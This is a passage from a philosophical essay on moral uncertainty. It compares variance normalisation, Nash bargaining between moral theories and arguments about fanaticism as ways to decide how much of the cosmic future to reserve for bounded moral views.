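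Moorhouse and MacAskill tentatively conclude that more should be at stake between extinction and the best future on the unbounded view than on either bounded view. This holds under variance normalisation and the pairwise method, the two approaches they find most plausible. When all the options are better than extinction, the unbounded view should therefore account for most of the difference between them. They add that comparisons between theories are too difficult for strong conclusions. Their conclusion also does not settle whether to choose the floor. Variance normalisation could give the total view somewhat more weight than the extinction-to-best rule does and still favour the floor, because a billionth of cosmic value is so small a part of what is at stake on the total view.

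### Equal say

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues defend variance normalisation with what they call the principle of equal say, which holds that theories in which a person has equal credence should have equal influence over her decisions. Common-unit comparisons can easily violate this principle. If average and total utilitarianism agree about worlds with one inhabitant, total utilitarianism will decide almost every real question about population, even for someone with much more credence in the average view. If they agree instead about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ inhabitants, average utilitarianism will decide almost everything.

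A theory can also gain influence if its claims are extreme. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues imagine someone who is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism and gives the rest of her credence to a view on which lying is wrong unless it does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If a life has the same value on both views, she should hardly ever lie, even to save billions of people.

The oldest statistical rule, proposed by the philosopher Ted Lockhart, does no better. It treats the gap between the best and worst options as equal on every theory. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues test it on Sophie, who has a 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying and a 99% credence in a utilitarianism whose best and worst outcomes are ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony. A murderer is at the door, and a lie would save her family. Options on the absolutist theory fall into two clusters, permissible and forbidden,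 so the gap between lying and telling the truth is the theory's full range. The rule sets that gap equal to the gap between the best and worst utilitarian outcomes, so Sophie must tell the truth, and would have to even if her credence in the ban were 0.000001%.

Variance normalisation gives that lie less weight, because theories whose values fall into two tight clusters have a large variance for their range. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also offer two more general arguments for variance normalisation.

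One argument for giving every theory the same variance is geometrical. It treats each theory as a point whose coordinates are the values the theory gives to the options. A theory that gives every option the same value can't affect a decision, so a theory's influence can be measured by its distance from the nearest theory of that kind. If a theory values two options at 4 and 1, the nearest theory that values them equally gives both 2.5, and the distance is √(1.5² + 1.5²), or about 2.1. For a fixed number of options, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so equalizing the distances also equalizes the variances. The argument assumes ordinary straight-line distance. Other measures of distance support other rules, including the one that equalizes the difference in value between each theory's worst and best options.

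The other argument comes from voting theory. If a person's credence in a moral theory rises very slightly, we should expect her decisions to improve by that theory's own standards. Under certain assumptions about ignorance, variance normalisation is the only rule that makes this expected improvement equal for every theory. If we count only how often the extra credence changes a decision, and ignore how much the change matters, we get a different rule, which equalises the average gap between two options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer variance normalisation because it follows from what they consider the most natural version of each argument.

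They must also say which options the variance covers. A narrow rule includes only the options now available. With two options, all narrow rules give the same result, because each theory's entire range is the difference in value between the two. MEC then reduces to a vote weighted by credence, and our decision-maker accepts the floor by 0.9 to 0.1. The margin would be the same if accepting the floor meant giving up half the universe, as long as the bounded view still favoured it.

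Narrow rules can also go round in circles. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe three options and three theories:

| Credence | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | C, B, A |
| 0.3 | A, C, B |
| 0.3 | B, A, C |

If these were three drafts of a guarantee and a committee compared them in pairs, B would beat A with 0.7 of the credence, C would beat B with 0.7, and A would beat C with 0.6.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore favour a broad rule, which takes the variance over all the decisions a person might face, weighted by her fundamental prior, the probabilities she would assign before seeing any evidence. On a broad rule, a decision about lying can be trivial for a utilitarian and momentous for a Kantian. Since evidence doesn't change the fundamental prior, discoveries in astronomy wouldn't change the weight of the total view. However, hardly anyone knows where a given option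 lies among all the options she could ever face. They accept this drawback because they aim to say which choices are correct, not to supply a procedure for making them.

### Insensitivity to stakes

Baker thinks giving moral theories an equal say is the wrong aim. He imagines someone who splits her credence equally between Peter Singer's very demanding views on helping the poor and Dudeism, a tongue-in-cheek religion modelled on a character in *The Big Lebowski* that advises everyone to take it easy. Intuitively, she should devote much more of her time and money to the poor than to bowling, because much more is at stake if Singer is right. Normalisation removes this difference in stakes and gives both views an equal say.

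The objection is strongest against narrow rules, and Baker reads the proposal in *Moral Uncertainty* as one. A defender of the broad rule can reply that it lets the stakes vary from one decision to another within each theory. This reply only partly succeeds, because the broad rule still stretches the differences within a theory on which nothing ever matters much until their overall spread equals that of Singer's theory. The person therefore can't represent Dudeism as a low-stakes theory in general.

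Cotton-Barratt and colleagues anticipate the complaint and concede that we can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. If a decision matters little according to a theory, they grant, we should presumably represent it that way. They disagree among themselves about whether giving theories equal say has any bearing on how the theories really compare. But they think it could be a sensible guide to action if there are no facts about how theories compare, or if acting on such facts would give high-stakes theories too much influence.

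Baker replies that we want both sensitivity to stakes and protection from fanatical theories, and that it is hard to see how MEC could provide both. The running example supports this, since variance normalisation gives almost no weight to a loss of 2 × 10²² lives, while a common-unit comparison lets a credence of one in two trillion decide the choice. He suspects that a method with a different structure, such as bargaining between theories, would do better.

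Still, a person with a credence of 0.1 in the total view is not like someone facing Pascal's mugger. One chance in ten is far above even Buffon's threshold, so she would have to take the total view into account even if she ignored every tiny probability. The size of the stakes on that view might seem fanatical, but if she refuses the floor, she does so because of a theory she considers a serious possibility. The charge of fanaticism is much more convincing against someone whose credence in the total view is close to the threshold of 5 × 10⁻¹³.

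### Decisions that follow new moral evidence

Gustafsson (2022) raises a more technical objection in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*. He mainly targets the policy of following whichever theory one finds most credible, but he argues that variance normalisation has the same defect. Suppose you have equal credence in two theories and are about to read a new argument that will raise your credence in one of them to, say, 0.6, but you don't know which. After reading it, you will choose between a compromise and a one-sided option, which is best according to the newly favoured theory.

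| | Value on the favoured theory | Value on the other theory |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided option | 5 | 1 |
| Compromise | 4 | 4 |

There are two options, so a narrow rule gives each theory's preferred option a 1 and the other a 0. The one-sided option wins by 0.6 to 0.4, whichever theory the argument supports. But if the first theory is true, there is a 0.6 chance that the argument will support it, so following this rule has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on that theory, while always compromising would yield 4. The same holds if the second theory is true. You can therefore know before reading the argument that following the rule is worse than compromising according to both theories.

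Long-term guarantees could easily run into this problem. A council that rewrote a floor whenever moral opinion shifted, each time to favour the leading theory, could end up with worse prospects according to every theory it took seriously than if it had kept to a compromise.

The options in this example oddly depend on which theory the argument supports, so Gustafsson gives a longer version in which a separate chance event determines the options. The result is the same. One might instead choose the best plan at the start and stick to it. Gustafsson objects that this would mean ignoring later moral evidence, and that options no longer available shouldn't affect what one ought to do now.

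MEC avoids the problem if the exchange rate between the theories stays fixed. With equal units, the one-sided option scores 3.4 and the compromise scores 4, so you choose the compromise in both situations. Other fixed rates may favour the one-sided option in one of the two situations, but never in both. This is also a defence of the broad version of variance normalisation, because measuring variance over an unchanging prior keeps the exchange rate fixed.

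Gustafsson also objects to the broad version because, without weights, the variance of an unbounded theory over all possible options is undefined. The fundamental prior supplies weights, but he finds it implausible that what a conscientious person should do now depends on her past priors. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues defend the prior by arguing that if the scale changed whenever she learned something, she could choose an option while knowing that she would afterwards wish she had chosen another.

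### Amplified theories

Another view is that theories are comparable because they all measure choiceworthiness on a single scale that is independent of any of them. MacAskill and colleagues take this view of many moral theories. It makes it meaningful to say that a murder is worse on one theory than a lie is on another, but it also increases the number of possible theories. For any theory and any positive number k, there is another theory that ranks everything the same way but makes everything k times as important. When k is above 1, philosophers call this an amplified version of the original.

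Gustafsson points out that the usual arguments for utilitarianism support no particular amplification of it, and he can't see how any argument could. This leaves it unclear how a person should divide her credence between a theory and its amplified versions. If the division is arbitrary, MEC's recommendations are arbitrary too, even though the theories are perfectly comparable.

In the running example, choosing the floor meant an expected loss of 2 × 10²¹ lives on the common-unit comparison. Now suppose the decision-maker has a credence of one in a hundred million in a version of the bounded view on which everything matters 10²⁰ times as much. That version alone adds 10⁻⁸ × 10²⁰ × 10¹⁰ = 10²² lives in the floor's favour, five times the expected loss. An amplified total view could reverse the verdict again, and there might be no final answer. If her credence in each version halves whenever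 the amplification doubles, every version contributes the same amount, and the sum grows without limit, as in the St. Petersburg game.

Baker argues that we can't dismiss the extreme versions as plainly false on the grounds we would use against Pascal's mugger. The mugger's story fits badly with everything else we know, but an amplified theory has the same implications as the original, explains them in the same way and is just as simple. He also argues that we can't know a theory is false merely because its amplification reaches the level we call fanatical. A theory with very slightly lower amplification might be true and would have struck us in the same way, so our judgment is too unreliable to count as knowledge.

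A better reply appeals to symmetry. If a person has no reason to favour any amplification, she also has no reason to favour larger ones for the bounded view than for the total view. Applying the same spread of amplifications to both theories multiplies the gain and the loss by the same average, which then cancels. The common-unit verdict survives provided the average is finite, which she could ensure by making her credence fall quickly enough as k rises. But "the same amplification" has no meaning until she has decided which version of the bounded view corresponds to which version of the total view. She would have to base that decision on the agreement about a single life.

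Variance normalisation removes the problem completely. Multiplying a theory by k also multiplies its standard deviation by k, so every amplified version is identical to the original after normalisation. This works because normalisation discards all information about how much is at stake on a theory overall, which is also why it gives Dudeism equal influence.

Gustafsson gives a qualified defence of MEC. Even if exchange rates between theories are arbitrary, someone who picks one and sticks to it will never follow a plan that is worse than another according to every theory she takes seriously. Our decision-maker must therefore apply the rate she uses for the floor to every other choice. If she equates the two views' ranges to accept the floor, she must also give up a chance to create a billion billion happy lives on the total view whenever doing so would secure one good life on the bounded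 view.

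## Bargaining between moral theories

Averaging across moral theories requires an exchange rate between their scales of value, and in the running example the result depended almost entirely on which rate the decision-maker chose. Bargaining does not require an exchange rate, just as two neighbours can agree on the price of a bicycle without knowing which of them would enjoy it more.

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord suggested that a morally uncertain person imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates bargain for one another's support and then vote, and the person acts on the result. In bargaining, delegates can concede an issue that is minor under their theory in return for support on one that is momentous under it. Without bargaining, a theory with more than half the seats would win every vote. The proposal doesn't specify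 how this trading works, so it is hard to tell what the parliament would decide about a floor.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, make one version precise. They drop the voting, treat each theory as a party to a negotiation, and apply a solution that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. For each theory, the model needs the value u of every option, the person's credence p, and the disagreement point d, which is the value of whatever happens if the parties fail to agree. With two theories, the Nash solution is the option with the highest

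(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂.

Each bracket is one theory's gain from the deal. The formula multiplies these gains, so an option scores zero if either theory gains nothing from it, however much the other gains.

The choice of units doesn't affect which option wins. If everything became a thousand times as important on theory 1, every option's score would be multiplied by 1000^p₁. An amplified version of a theory therefore has no more influence than the original. Listing a theory twice and dividing the credence between the copies doesn't change the result either, because the copies' exponents add up to the original exponent.

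### How large a floor the delegates would accept

Suppose the delegates of the total view and of a quickly satisfied view have to divide the reachable universe. Let x be the share reserved for the quickly satisfied view. The total view values the division at 1 − x, treating the reserved share as lost. The other view values it at x/(x + s), where s is the share that would achieve half of all the value possible on that view. Let s be 10⁻⁹, or 20 galaxies. (Here and below, the sums about dividing the universe are illustrations, not the cited authors' own.) If the credences are equal and a failure to agree is worth zero to both sides, the Nash solution maximises

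(1 − x) × x/(x + s).

Setting the derivative to zero gives

x² + 2sx − s = 0

x = √(s² + s) − s ≈ √s ≈ 3.2 × 10⁻⁵.

That is about 630,000 galaxies, over 30,000 times the billionth in the running example. Each view still achieves 99.997% of the value it could have had. The delegates would go beyond a billionth because doubling the floor from there lowers the total view's value by only another billionth and raises the other view's value from a half to two thirds of its maximum.

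Credences affect the reserved share, x, less than one might expect. x is roughly √(s × p/(1 − p)), where p is the credence in the quickly satisfied view. At p = 0.01, the share is still about 64,000 galaxies, and at one in a million it is about 620.

MEC can give the same answer. If we put both views on a scale from 0 to 1 and average them with equal weights, the best x is again about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. If we instead choose units so that the first tiny share is worth the same on both views, the average favours no floor, but the bargain does not change.

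The reserved share does depend on s. If a single star achieved half the possible value on the quickly satisfied view, s would be 5 × 10⁻²² and the bargain would reserve just under half a galaxy. The reserved share exceeds a billionth (20 galaxies) only if s is above about 10⁻¹⁸ (2,000 stars). So someone with the very low ceiling needed to prefer the common-sense utopia to the 0.001% gamble can't use this bargain to justify giving up 20 galaxies.

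### If the delegates fail to agree

When people negotiate, there is usually a fact about what will happen if the talks fail, which is called the disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt admit that there is no such fact for moral theories, since the bargaining is only a metaphor. They consider a disagreement point that gives each theory the worst value it could get from any option worth considering. They also consider a lottery that puts each theory in charge with a probability equal to the credence in it, and a fixed outcome, such as doing nothing.

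Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) propose a different approach in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*. They want to justify dividing donations among causes according to the donor's credences. On their account, each moral theory has a representative who owns a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in that theory. Each representative spends their share as the theory recommends unless the representatives agree on a better deal.

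The worked bargain shows how much depends on this choice:

| If there is no deal | Reserved share | Galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| Both views get nothing | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 630,000 |
| A fair coin decides which view gets everything | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 630,000 |
| The quickly satisfied view gets 99.99% of its possible value, the total view nothing | 3.2 × 10⁻³ | 63 million |
| The total view gets 99.99% of its possible value, the other view nothing | 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 6,300 |
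| Each view owns half the universe | 0.5 | 10 billion |

For a total utilitarian, a coin toss for everything and an equal division are equally good. On the quickly satisfied view, the coin toss is worth 0.5 and the equal division 0.999999998. After an equal division, that view's delegate already owns ten billion galaxies and has almost nothing to gain from a deal. Giving up any of them would make her slightly worse off, so she keeps them all. The total utilitarian then loses half of cosmic value, even though the other delegate could have done almost as well with a tiny fraction of her galaxies.

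A defender of the ownership model can reply that this delegate would accept almost any offer for most of her share. Cutting it from half the universe to a thousandth would lower her view's value by only about a millionth of its maximum, so she should accept the cut in return for, say, a slight reduction in the risk of catastrophe. Kaczmarek and colleagues illustrate such a deal with Jane, who is equally torn between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that we should not create new people. If she gives half her money to a fertility charity and half to a contraception charity, the two donations cancel out. Suppose each theory assigns 10 to its favourite charity, −10 to the opposing charity, and 3 to malaria nets. Both representatives then prefer spending everything on nets to splitting the money, which is also the Nash solution.

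Even an option that nobody would choose can affect the bargain through the disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a grant-maker who is unsure whether animals matter morally. He has four applications:

| | All sentient creatures count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 10 | 10 |
| Vegan leaflets | 20 | 0 |
| Disease eradication | 15 | 9 |
| Painful experiments on rats | −50 | 0 |

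Suppose his credences are equal and the disagreement point is the worst value that each theory assigns to any application. Without the rat experiments, that point is 10 and 0, and disease eradication wins with a score of 5 × 9 = 45, against zero for cash transfers. Including the rat experiments lowers the point to −50 and 0. Cash transfers then win with 60 × 10 = 600, against 65 × 9 = 585 for disease eradication, so adding a hopeless application changes the winner. To prevent this, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt propose ignoring any option that another beats on at least one theory and matches on the rest. Without that rule, someone could change the size of a floor by proposing an absurd alternative.

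### Bargains between groups

People who hold different moral views can also bargain with one another. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider a future that contains "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that derive far more well-being from resources than humans can. They compare three policies:

- A gives all resources to humans.
- B gives all resources to super-beneficiaries.
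- C gives 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans.

For a total utilitarian, C is about 99.99% as good as B. They think C may also be over 90% as good as A from an ordinary human perspective, because digital minds would make the world so rich. They would therefore reduce the chances of both A and B to make C more likely, either to hedge against moral error or as realpolitik. The human share in C would be two million galaxies, a hundred thousand times the floor in the running example.

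Shulman and Bostrom expect such a bargain to be harder to keep than to describe. Digital minds could multiply quickly and live on very little, so an equal basic income for everyone might fall below what a human needs to survive. A floor that promises every living person an equal share has this problem, while reserving a fixed share for humans requires a justification for favouring them over minds of equal moral status. One suggestion is to create a large majority of digital minds who have good lives and want to uphold the arrangement. Shulman and Bostrom then ask whether engineering someone's preferences to secure their consent would be wrong, and test the idea by asking whether we would accept the same treatment of human children.

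Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes a deal that sets aside an even smaller share of resources. People with common-sense values turn the Milky Way into their utopia, and total utilitarians settle all the other galaxies. The first group gets only one galaxy out of 20 billion, or a twentieth of a billionth, yet both groups get a future close to the best possible by their own standards. Groups can also gain from trade if they care about different places or times, or if they can share a "hybrid good", such as a society whose members are both blissful (for hedonists) and wise (for those who value wisdom).

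Two groups that both value resources in proportion to their quantity have much less to gain from bargaining. If each thinks the other's use of a galaxy is nearly worthless, every galaxy one group gains is a loss to the other. Forethought compares them to two people who agree that worship matters but worship different gods. It concludes that we should aim to satisfy the views that need only a small share of resources, since this could leave nearly all cosmic resources for other uses.

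The timing of a bargain also matters. People today might be content with goods that soon stop adding much to their lives. Forethought warns that once people are extremely rich, their remaining wants may grow in proportion to resources, making people harder to satisfy. This is a reason to agree on a floor early, though an early agreement is also more likely to lock in a mistake.

A floor may also need collective funding. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* defines a moral public good as something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. Each person may prefer to spend her resources on herself, although everyone would be better off if all contributed. A guarantee for strangers in the distant future fits this description. An owner who cares only a little about such strangers might not give up a star on her own, but might vote for a rule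 that took one from everybody.

Threats are a serious obstacle to all of these deals. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob gives her resources. Whether or not he agrees, he will probably think the world is worse than if she had never been involved. Forethought argues that on views that give suffering much more weight than happiness, most of the future's value could be lost even if people used only a small fraction of resources to carry out threats. People with the right moral views might also be less willing to make threats, and so lose much of what they own to people who make them.

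In the Nash model, a threat worsens the other side's disagreement point. If the total view's side could credibly threaten an outcome nine times as bad for the other side as that side's best outcome is good, the reserved share in the worked bargain would fall from 630,000 galaxies to 200,000. An enforced ban on extreme suffering would rule out many such threats, which is another reason to include one in a floor. Shulman and Bostrom raise a related objection, that basing morality on bargaining power comes dangerously close to "might makes right". Bargaining between theories avoids this problem if credences set the weights and nobody's power affects the disagreement point.

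### One decision or many

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's most damaging objection to the Nash approach is that its verdicts depend on how one groups decisions together. Jenny has to choose between killing one person and letting two die. She also has to give a million dollars either to reducing extinction risk or to local homeless people. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and in a common-sense view:

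| | Total utilitarianism | Common-sense view |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help homeless people | −10 | 10 |

If she considers the two choices together, the Nash solution is the second row, which follows each theory on the choice that is more important under that theory. If she considers the choices separately, with each theory's worst available value as the disagreement point, she should toss a fair coin for each one, which gives her a one in four chance of both killing someone and helping the homeless, a bad combination under both theories.

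Deciding on a floor alone is also a choice between two options. With credences of 0.1 in the total view and 0.9 in a bounded view that favours the floor, and the same kind of disagreement point, the Nash solution is a lottery that adopts the floor with probability 0.9. The probability would be the same even if the floor gave up half the universe, as long as each view still favoured the same option. But if the delegates also had to decide how to use all the other galaxies, the total view's delegate would readily concede the floor in exchange for a better deal on those.

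Nobody can consider all her decisions at once, so a usable theory has to give roughly consistent answers when she considers a few at a time. MEC does this when the issues are separable and the exchange rate is fixed. Kaczmarek and colleagues call achieving this consistency the main challenge for bargaining approaches. They think that when someone faces several choices, it seems appropriate at first sight to give priority in each to the theories on which that choice is unusually important. Judging whether a choice is unusually important requires some idea of the others, but people drafting a floor could at least negotiate it together with the rules for the rest of the universe. They would also have to decide in advance how the deal should change if moral opinion shifts.

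Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also object to how the model handles compromise. Someone torn between two charities may want to split her money. If both theories treat value as proportional to spending, the Nash solution permits this, but it also permits tossing a weighted coin and giving everything to the winner. They doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy with the coin. The objection is weaker for a floor that benefits a quickly satisfied view, because tossing a fair coin for the whole universe would give each view only half its possible value in expectation, compared with 99.997% under the bargain in the worked example.

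### Fanaticism at the bargaining table

In another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, Heiyau is almost sure that insects can't feel anything. But about 10¹⁹ of them are alive at any time, over a billion for every human, so even her very small credence that they can suffer puts an enormous amount at stake. She therefore devotes nearly all her time and money to a project she thinks is almost certainly worthless. Bargaining makes this outcome less likely, since the delegates of her more credible theories would have to agree to it.

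It doesn't rule it out. Suppose she has a credence of 99% in one theory and 1% in another, and each favours a different option. On Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's formula, the less credible theory wins outright if

p₂/p₁ > (loss to theory 1 from conceding / further loss to theory 1 if talks fail) × (gain to theory 2 from the deal / gain to theory 2 from winning instead of conceding).

The theory with 99% of the credence has to give way if it would lose more than 100 times as much from a breakdown in bargaining as from conceding. This assumes that a breakdown would be no worse for the less credible theory than conceding. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt can't say whether the 100-times condition holds in realistic cases, because that depends on the disagreement point, which is the outcome if bargaining breaks down.

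Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that a theory can't gain influence by assigning higher stakes. They describe a donor who can either save a child from malaria or fund a charity that claims to save souls from hell, according to a religion she almost entirely disbelieves. Multiplying the value that religion places on a soul by ten doesn't change the Nash solution. Their disagreement point also limits an unlikely theory's influence, because a rival theory that already owns 99% of the resources is under little pressure to concede. But in the worked bargain, the same disagreement point gave the quickly satisfied view half the universe.

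The formula also applies to the floor. Suppose a breakdown is worth zero on both views, and the outcome without the floor is worth zero on the quickly satisfied view. The total view's delegate should then concede a billionth of the universe if the credence in the other view is above about one in a billion. If the outcome without the floor would already have 99% of the value possible on that other view, the threshold rises to one in ten million. The concession is so small that almost nothing is lost on the more credible view, though it may look fanatical to let a view that is almost certainly false decide the matter. Under the common-unit comparison, by contrast, a credence of one in two trillion in the total view was enough to deny ten billion people their guarantee.

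In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least one version of MEC, and that concern about fanaticism is the best reason to disagree. The published version, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), leaves open which is better.

### Selling a small universe

Bargaining prevents a theory from gaining influence through its choice of units, but each delegate still judges gambles by her own theory's standards. The total view's delegate would give up nearly everything she is likely to control for a modest chance of controlling vastly more. Wei Dai drew an awkward conclusion from this in 2014.

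He imagined Tom, a total utilitarian, and Eve, an egoist, who think it equally likely that the universe can support about 10¹²⁰ computing operations or a number too large to write out in ordinary notation. They agree that if the universe is small, Tom will give Eve all his savings, a million dollars, and if it is large, Eve will give Tom $100,000. Tom is happy with these terms because he has so much more at stake in the large universe.

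The delegates in a moral parliament would make similar deals. Our universe now seems to be the small kind, so the delegates who care most about astronomical waste would already have traded away their influence here, leaving control to those who care little about it. So the total utilitarian part of a morally uncertain person should hardly object to losing 20 galaxies.

Suppose the delegates in the worked bargain negotiate while thinking they are equally likely to be in our universe or in one with K times the resources, and that the quickly satisfied view needs the same number of galaxies in either. The Nash solution now reserves about √(Ks/2) of our universe for that view, which accepts a slightly smaller share of the larger universe in exchange. If K is a million, the reserved share is 2%, or 450 million galaxies. If K is above two billion, the total view's delegate gives up all of our universe.

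Dai had doubts, because he still cared about astronomical waste even when he imagined having always known that the universe was small. He wrote that either he had no moral parliament at the time or its delegates weren't clever enough to make the deal. Updateless decision theory, which recommends acting on the policy one would have chosen before seeing the evidence, might still justify honouring a deal that nobody made. But that theory is unfinished, and it is unclear how it applies to human beings. The argument made Dai more sceptical of the moral parliament. He also saw a drawback to forbidding such trades, since a person whose theories can't trade may choose an option that all of them consider worse than another available one.

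In his later post, *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Dai grants that a total utilitarian may reject the argument, and considers how she might influence larger universes from here. If our universe is a simulation running inside a much richer one, those inside the simulation might escape through a software flaw, or the simulators might let them out from altruism. Dai suggests that a future superintelligence could use some of our universe's resources to look for such opportunities. Losing a billionth of those resources would probably matter little to the search, but a floor that locked in a philosophical error could matter far more, because Dai thinks a mistake in this kind of reasoning could forfeit more value than our universe contains. He isn't sure whether the idea is a form of Pascal's mugging, but replies that he isn't proposing to pay the mugger, only to put our descendants in a position to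 work out whether they should.

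## Whether fanaticism can be avoided at an acceptable price

Most people want to refuse the 0.001% gamble on a near-best future. Beckstead and Thomas argue, using a story that doesn't involve galaxies, that every way of refusing such gambles has unwelcome consequences.

Someone on her deathbed holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. She accepts, and he offers 100 years with probability 0.999², then 1,000 years with probability 0.999³. Each exchange multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance of getting them by 0.1%. After 50,000 exchanges, her ticket promises 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and she dies that night.

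If each exchange was an improvement and "better than" is transitive (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C), the last ticket is better than the first. Accepting this is fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. She can avoid it by refusing one of the exchanges however many years the devil adds, which is timidity. Or she can approve of every exchange but deny that the last ticket is better than the first, which means giving up transitivity. These are her only options, because a finite number of small reductions can take a probability from 1 down to any positive number, and a stricter standard of "small" only makes the sequence longer.

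Under the views in earlier sections, she stops trading at very different points. (The sums about tickets and floors, here and below, are illustrations and do not come from the cited papers.) If the value of extra years has the exponential ceiling used earlier, with k at 1,000 years, she makes four exchanges and has a 99.6% chance of 10,000 years. She refuses the fifth because 100,000 years would be worth only 0.005% more to her. If she instead cuts off tails at Buffon's threshold, she makes about 9,200 exchanges and stops only when her chance of living out the week is about 1 in 10,000. By the definition she isn't a fanatic, though in practice the difference may be small.

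Few people in this debate give up transitivity, partly because circular preferences leave a person open to money pumps. Beckstead and Thomas mostly set this option aside, but they accept that the severe drawbacks of the other options are a fair reason to take it more seriously.

### What it costs to be timid

Timidity rules out trades that look plainly good at ordinary probabilities, though it sounds mild when the person already expects an enormous payoff. Beckstead and Thomas describe a raffle with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Someone changes the raffle so that 99 wins in a hundred save 10,000 lives and the other one fails, saving 999. A further change raises the prize to 100,000 and lowers the number saved in a failure to 998. After 1,000 such changes, a failure saves nobody and a success saves 10¹⁰⁰³ people. A timid theory must sometimes deny that the final raffle is better than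 the original, so it must reject a step that risks one life for an almost certain tenfold gain.

Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, argues for fanaticism using a choice between charities that he calls Dyson's Wager, after the physicist Freeman Dyson. A donor can spend $2,000 on bednets, which will certainly save one life, or on research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that should be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Expected value favours the research even if that chance is one in 10¹⁰⁰. Wilkinson's own intuition is against the research, but he argues that following it commits us to worse conclusions. His arguments assume the total view, but not that we should maximise expected value.

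One of them concerns lotteries that differ only in scale. If one lottery is at least as good as another, multiplying all the value in both by the same number shouldn't reverse the ranking. Now suppose someone denies fanaticism, so that for some sure good v and some small probability ε, no prize at probability ε is better than v. If she would give up some smaller sure good for a prize at probability ε, then scaling up both options until the smaller good is as large as v reverses her ranking. If she wouldn't give up any smaller good, then even the most trivial sure benefit is at least as good as any prize at probability ε. In that case, somewhere between ε and 1, there are two probabilities as close together as we like such that no prize at the lower one, however large, is better than a trivial benefit at the higher one.

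The exponential ceiling, with k at 10⁹ galaxies, produces the reversal. A 1% chance of a billion galaxies is worth 0.0063, about six times as much as a million galaxies for certain. If we multiply both amounts by 20, the certain 20 million galaxies are worth 0.0198, about twice as much as a 1% chance of 20 billion.

Whether this is a fault depends on why she uses the curve. If she accepts the total view and uses the curve only to express caution about risk, she has reversed her choice even though every amount of value grew by the same factor. If she thinks value itself levels off, 20 times the galaxies is not 20 times the value, so her reversal breaks no rule. The argument is therefore stronger against cautious total utilitarians than against people who think value has a ceiling.

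### Egypt and the Indus Valley

Wilkinson also revives the objection about ancient Egypt. His principle of Background Independence says that adding the same amount of past value to every possible outcome should not change which option is better. A person with the bounded function x/(x + 1) violates this principle, because the gambles she should take depend on how much value already exists, including value that none of her options affects.

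The exponential curve satisfies Background Independence for good outcomes, as the case of the alien galaxies showed. But Jeffrey Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) shows that when we extend such a curve to bad outcomes, it must keep bending downwards to satisfy Background Independence, so it falls without limit. Anyone who uses the curve is then fanatical about avoiding tiny chances of vast suffering. With k at 10⁹ galaxies, 20 billion galaxies of misery would be about 500 million times as bad as the best future is good. A floor that removed a two-in-a-billion chance of such a dystopia would do as much good as creating the best future from nothing.

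A theory can satisfy Background Independence and still choose badly when the background is uncertain. Suppose the choice is between a sure good v and a chance ε of an enormous prize, and nobody knows how much value exists elsewhere. If the background falls short of a given total, the sure good raises the total to that level only when the shortfall is v or less. The gamble does so in a fraction ε of all cases in which the background falls short, as long as the prize is large enough. If the background is uncertain enough, shortfalls of v or less are so rare that the gamble is at least as likely as the sure good to reach every total, and more likely to reach some, which means it stochastically dominates the sure good.

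Wilkinson imagines that the uncertainty is about life in the ancient Indus Valley. Whatever she learned about the valley, a person who denies fanaticism would prefer the sure good, or at least would not prefer the gamble. Yet dominance requires her to prefer the gamble until she finds out. She could spend years excavating to reach a judgment she can already predict.

For a sure gain of 20 galaxies against a one-in-a-billion chance, background uncertainty is wide enough if, for example, it follows a Cauchy distribution (a bell-like curve with very heavy tails) with half its probability more than 20 billion galaxies' worth of value from the centre. This may not be far-fetched. Wilkinson cites Tarsney's argument that reasonable uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets has roughly the right shape for chances of one in a billion, and probably for much smaller ones. If so, a person who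 rejects fanaticism but accepts dominance will often choose as a fanatic would.

### The same principles against the fanatic

Russell shows that fanatics can't keep the principles that timid people break either, which makes these arguments much weaker. One of the two arguments he assesses comes from Beckstead and Thomas, who first claim that a much higher chance of many more happy lives is better than a low chance of fewer. They add that this should hold whatever is happening in a distant galaxy, which lets them run the devil's series of exchanges. The general principle behind the added claim is separability for gambles: if one gamble is better than another, it remains better when the same faraway gamble is added to both, whether that gamble is independent or correlated.

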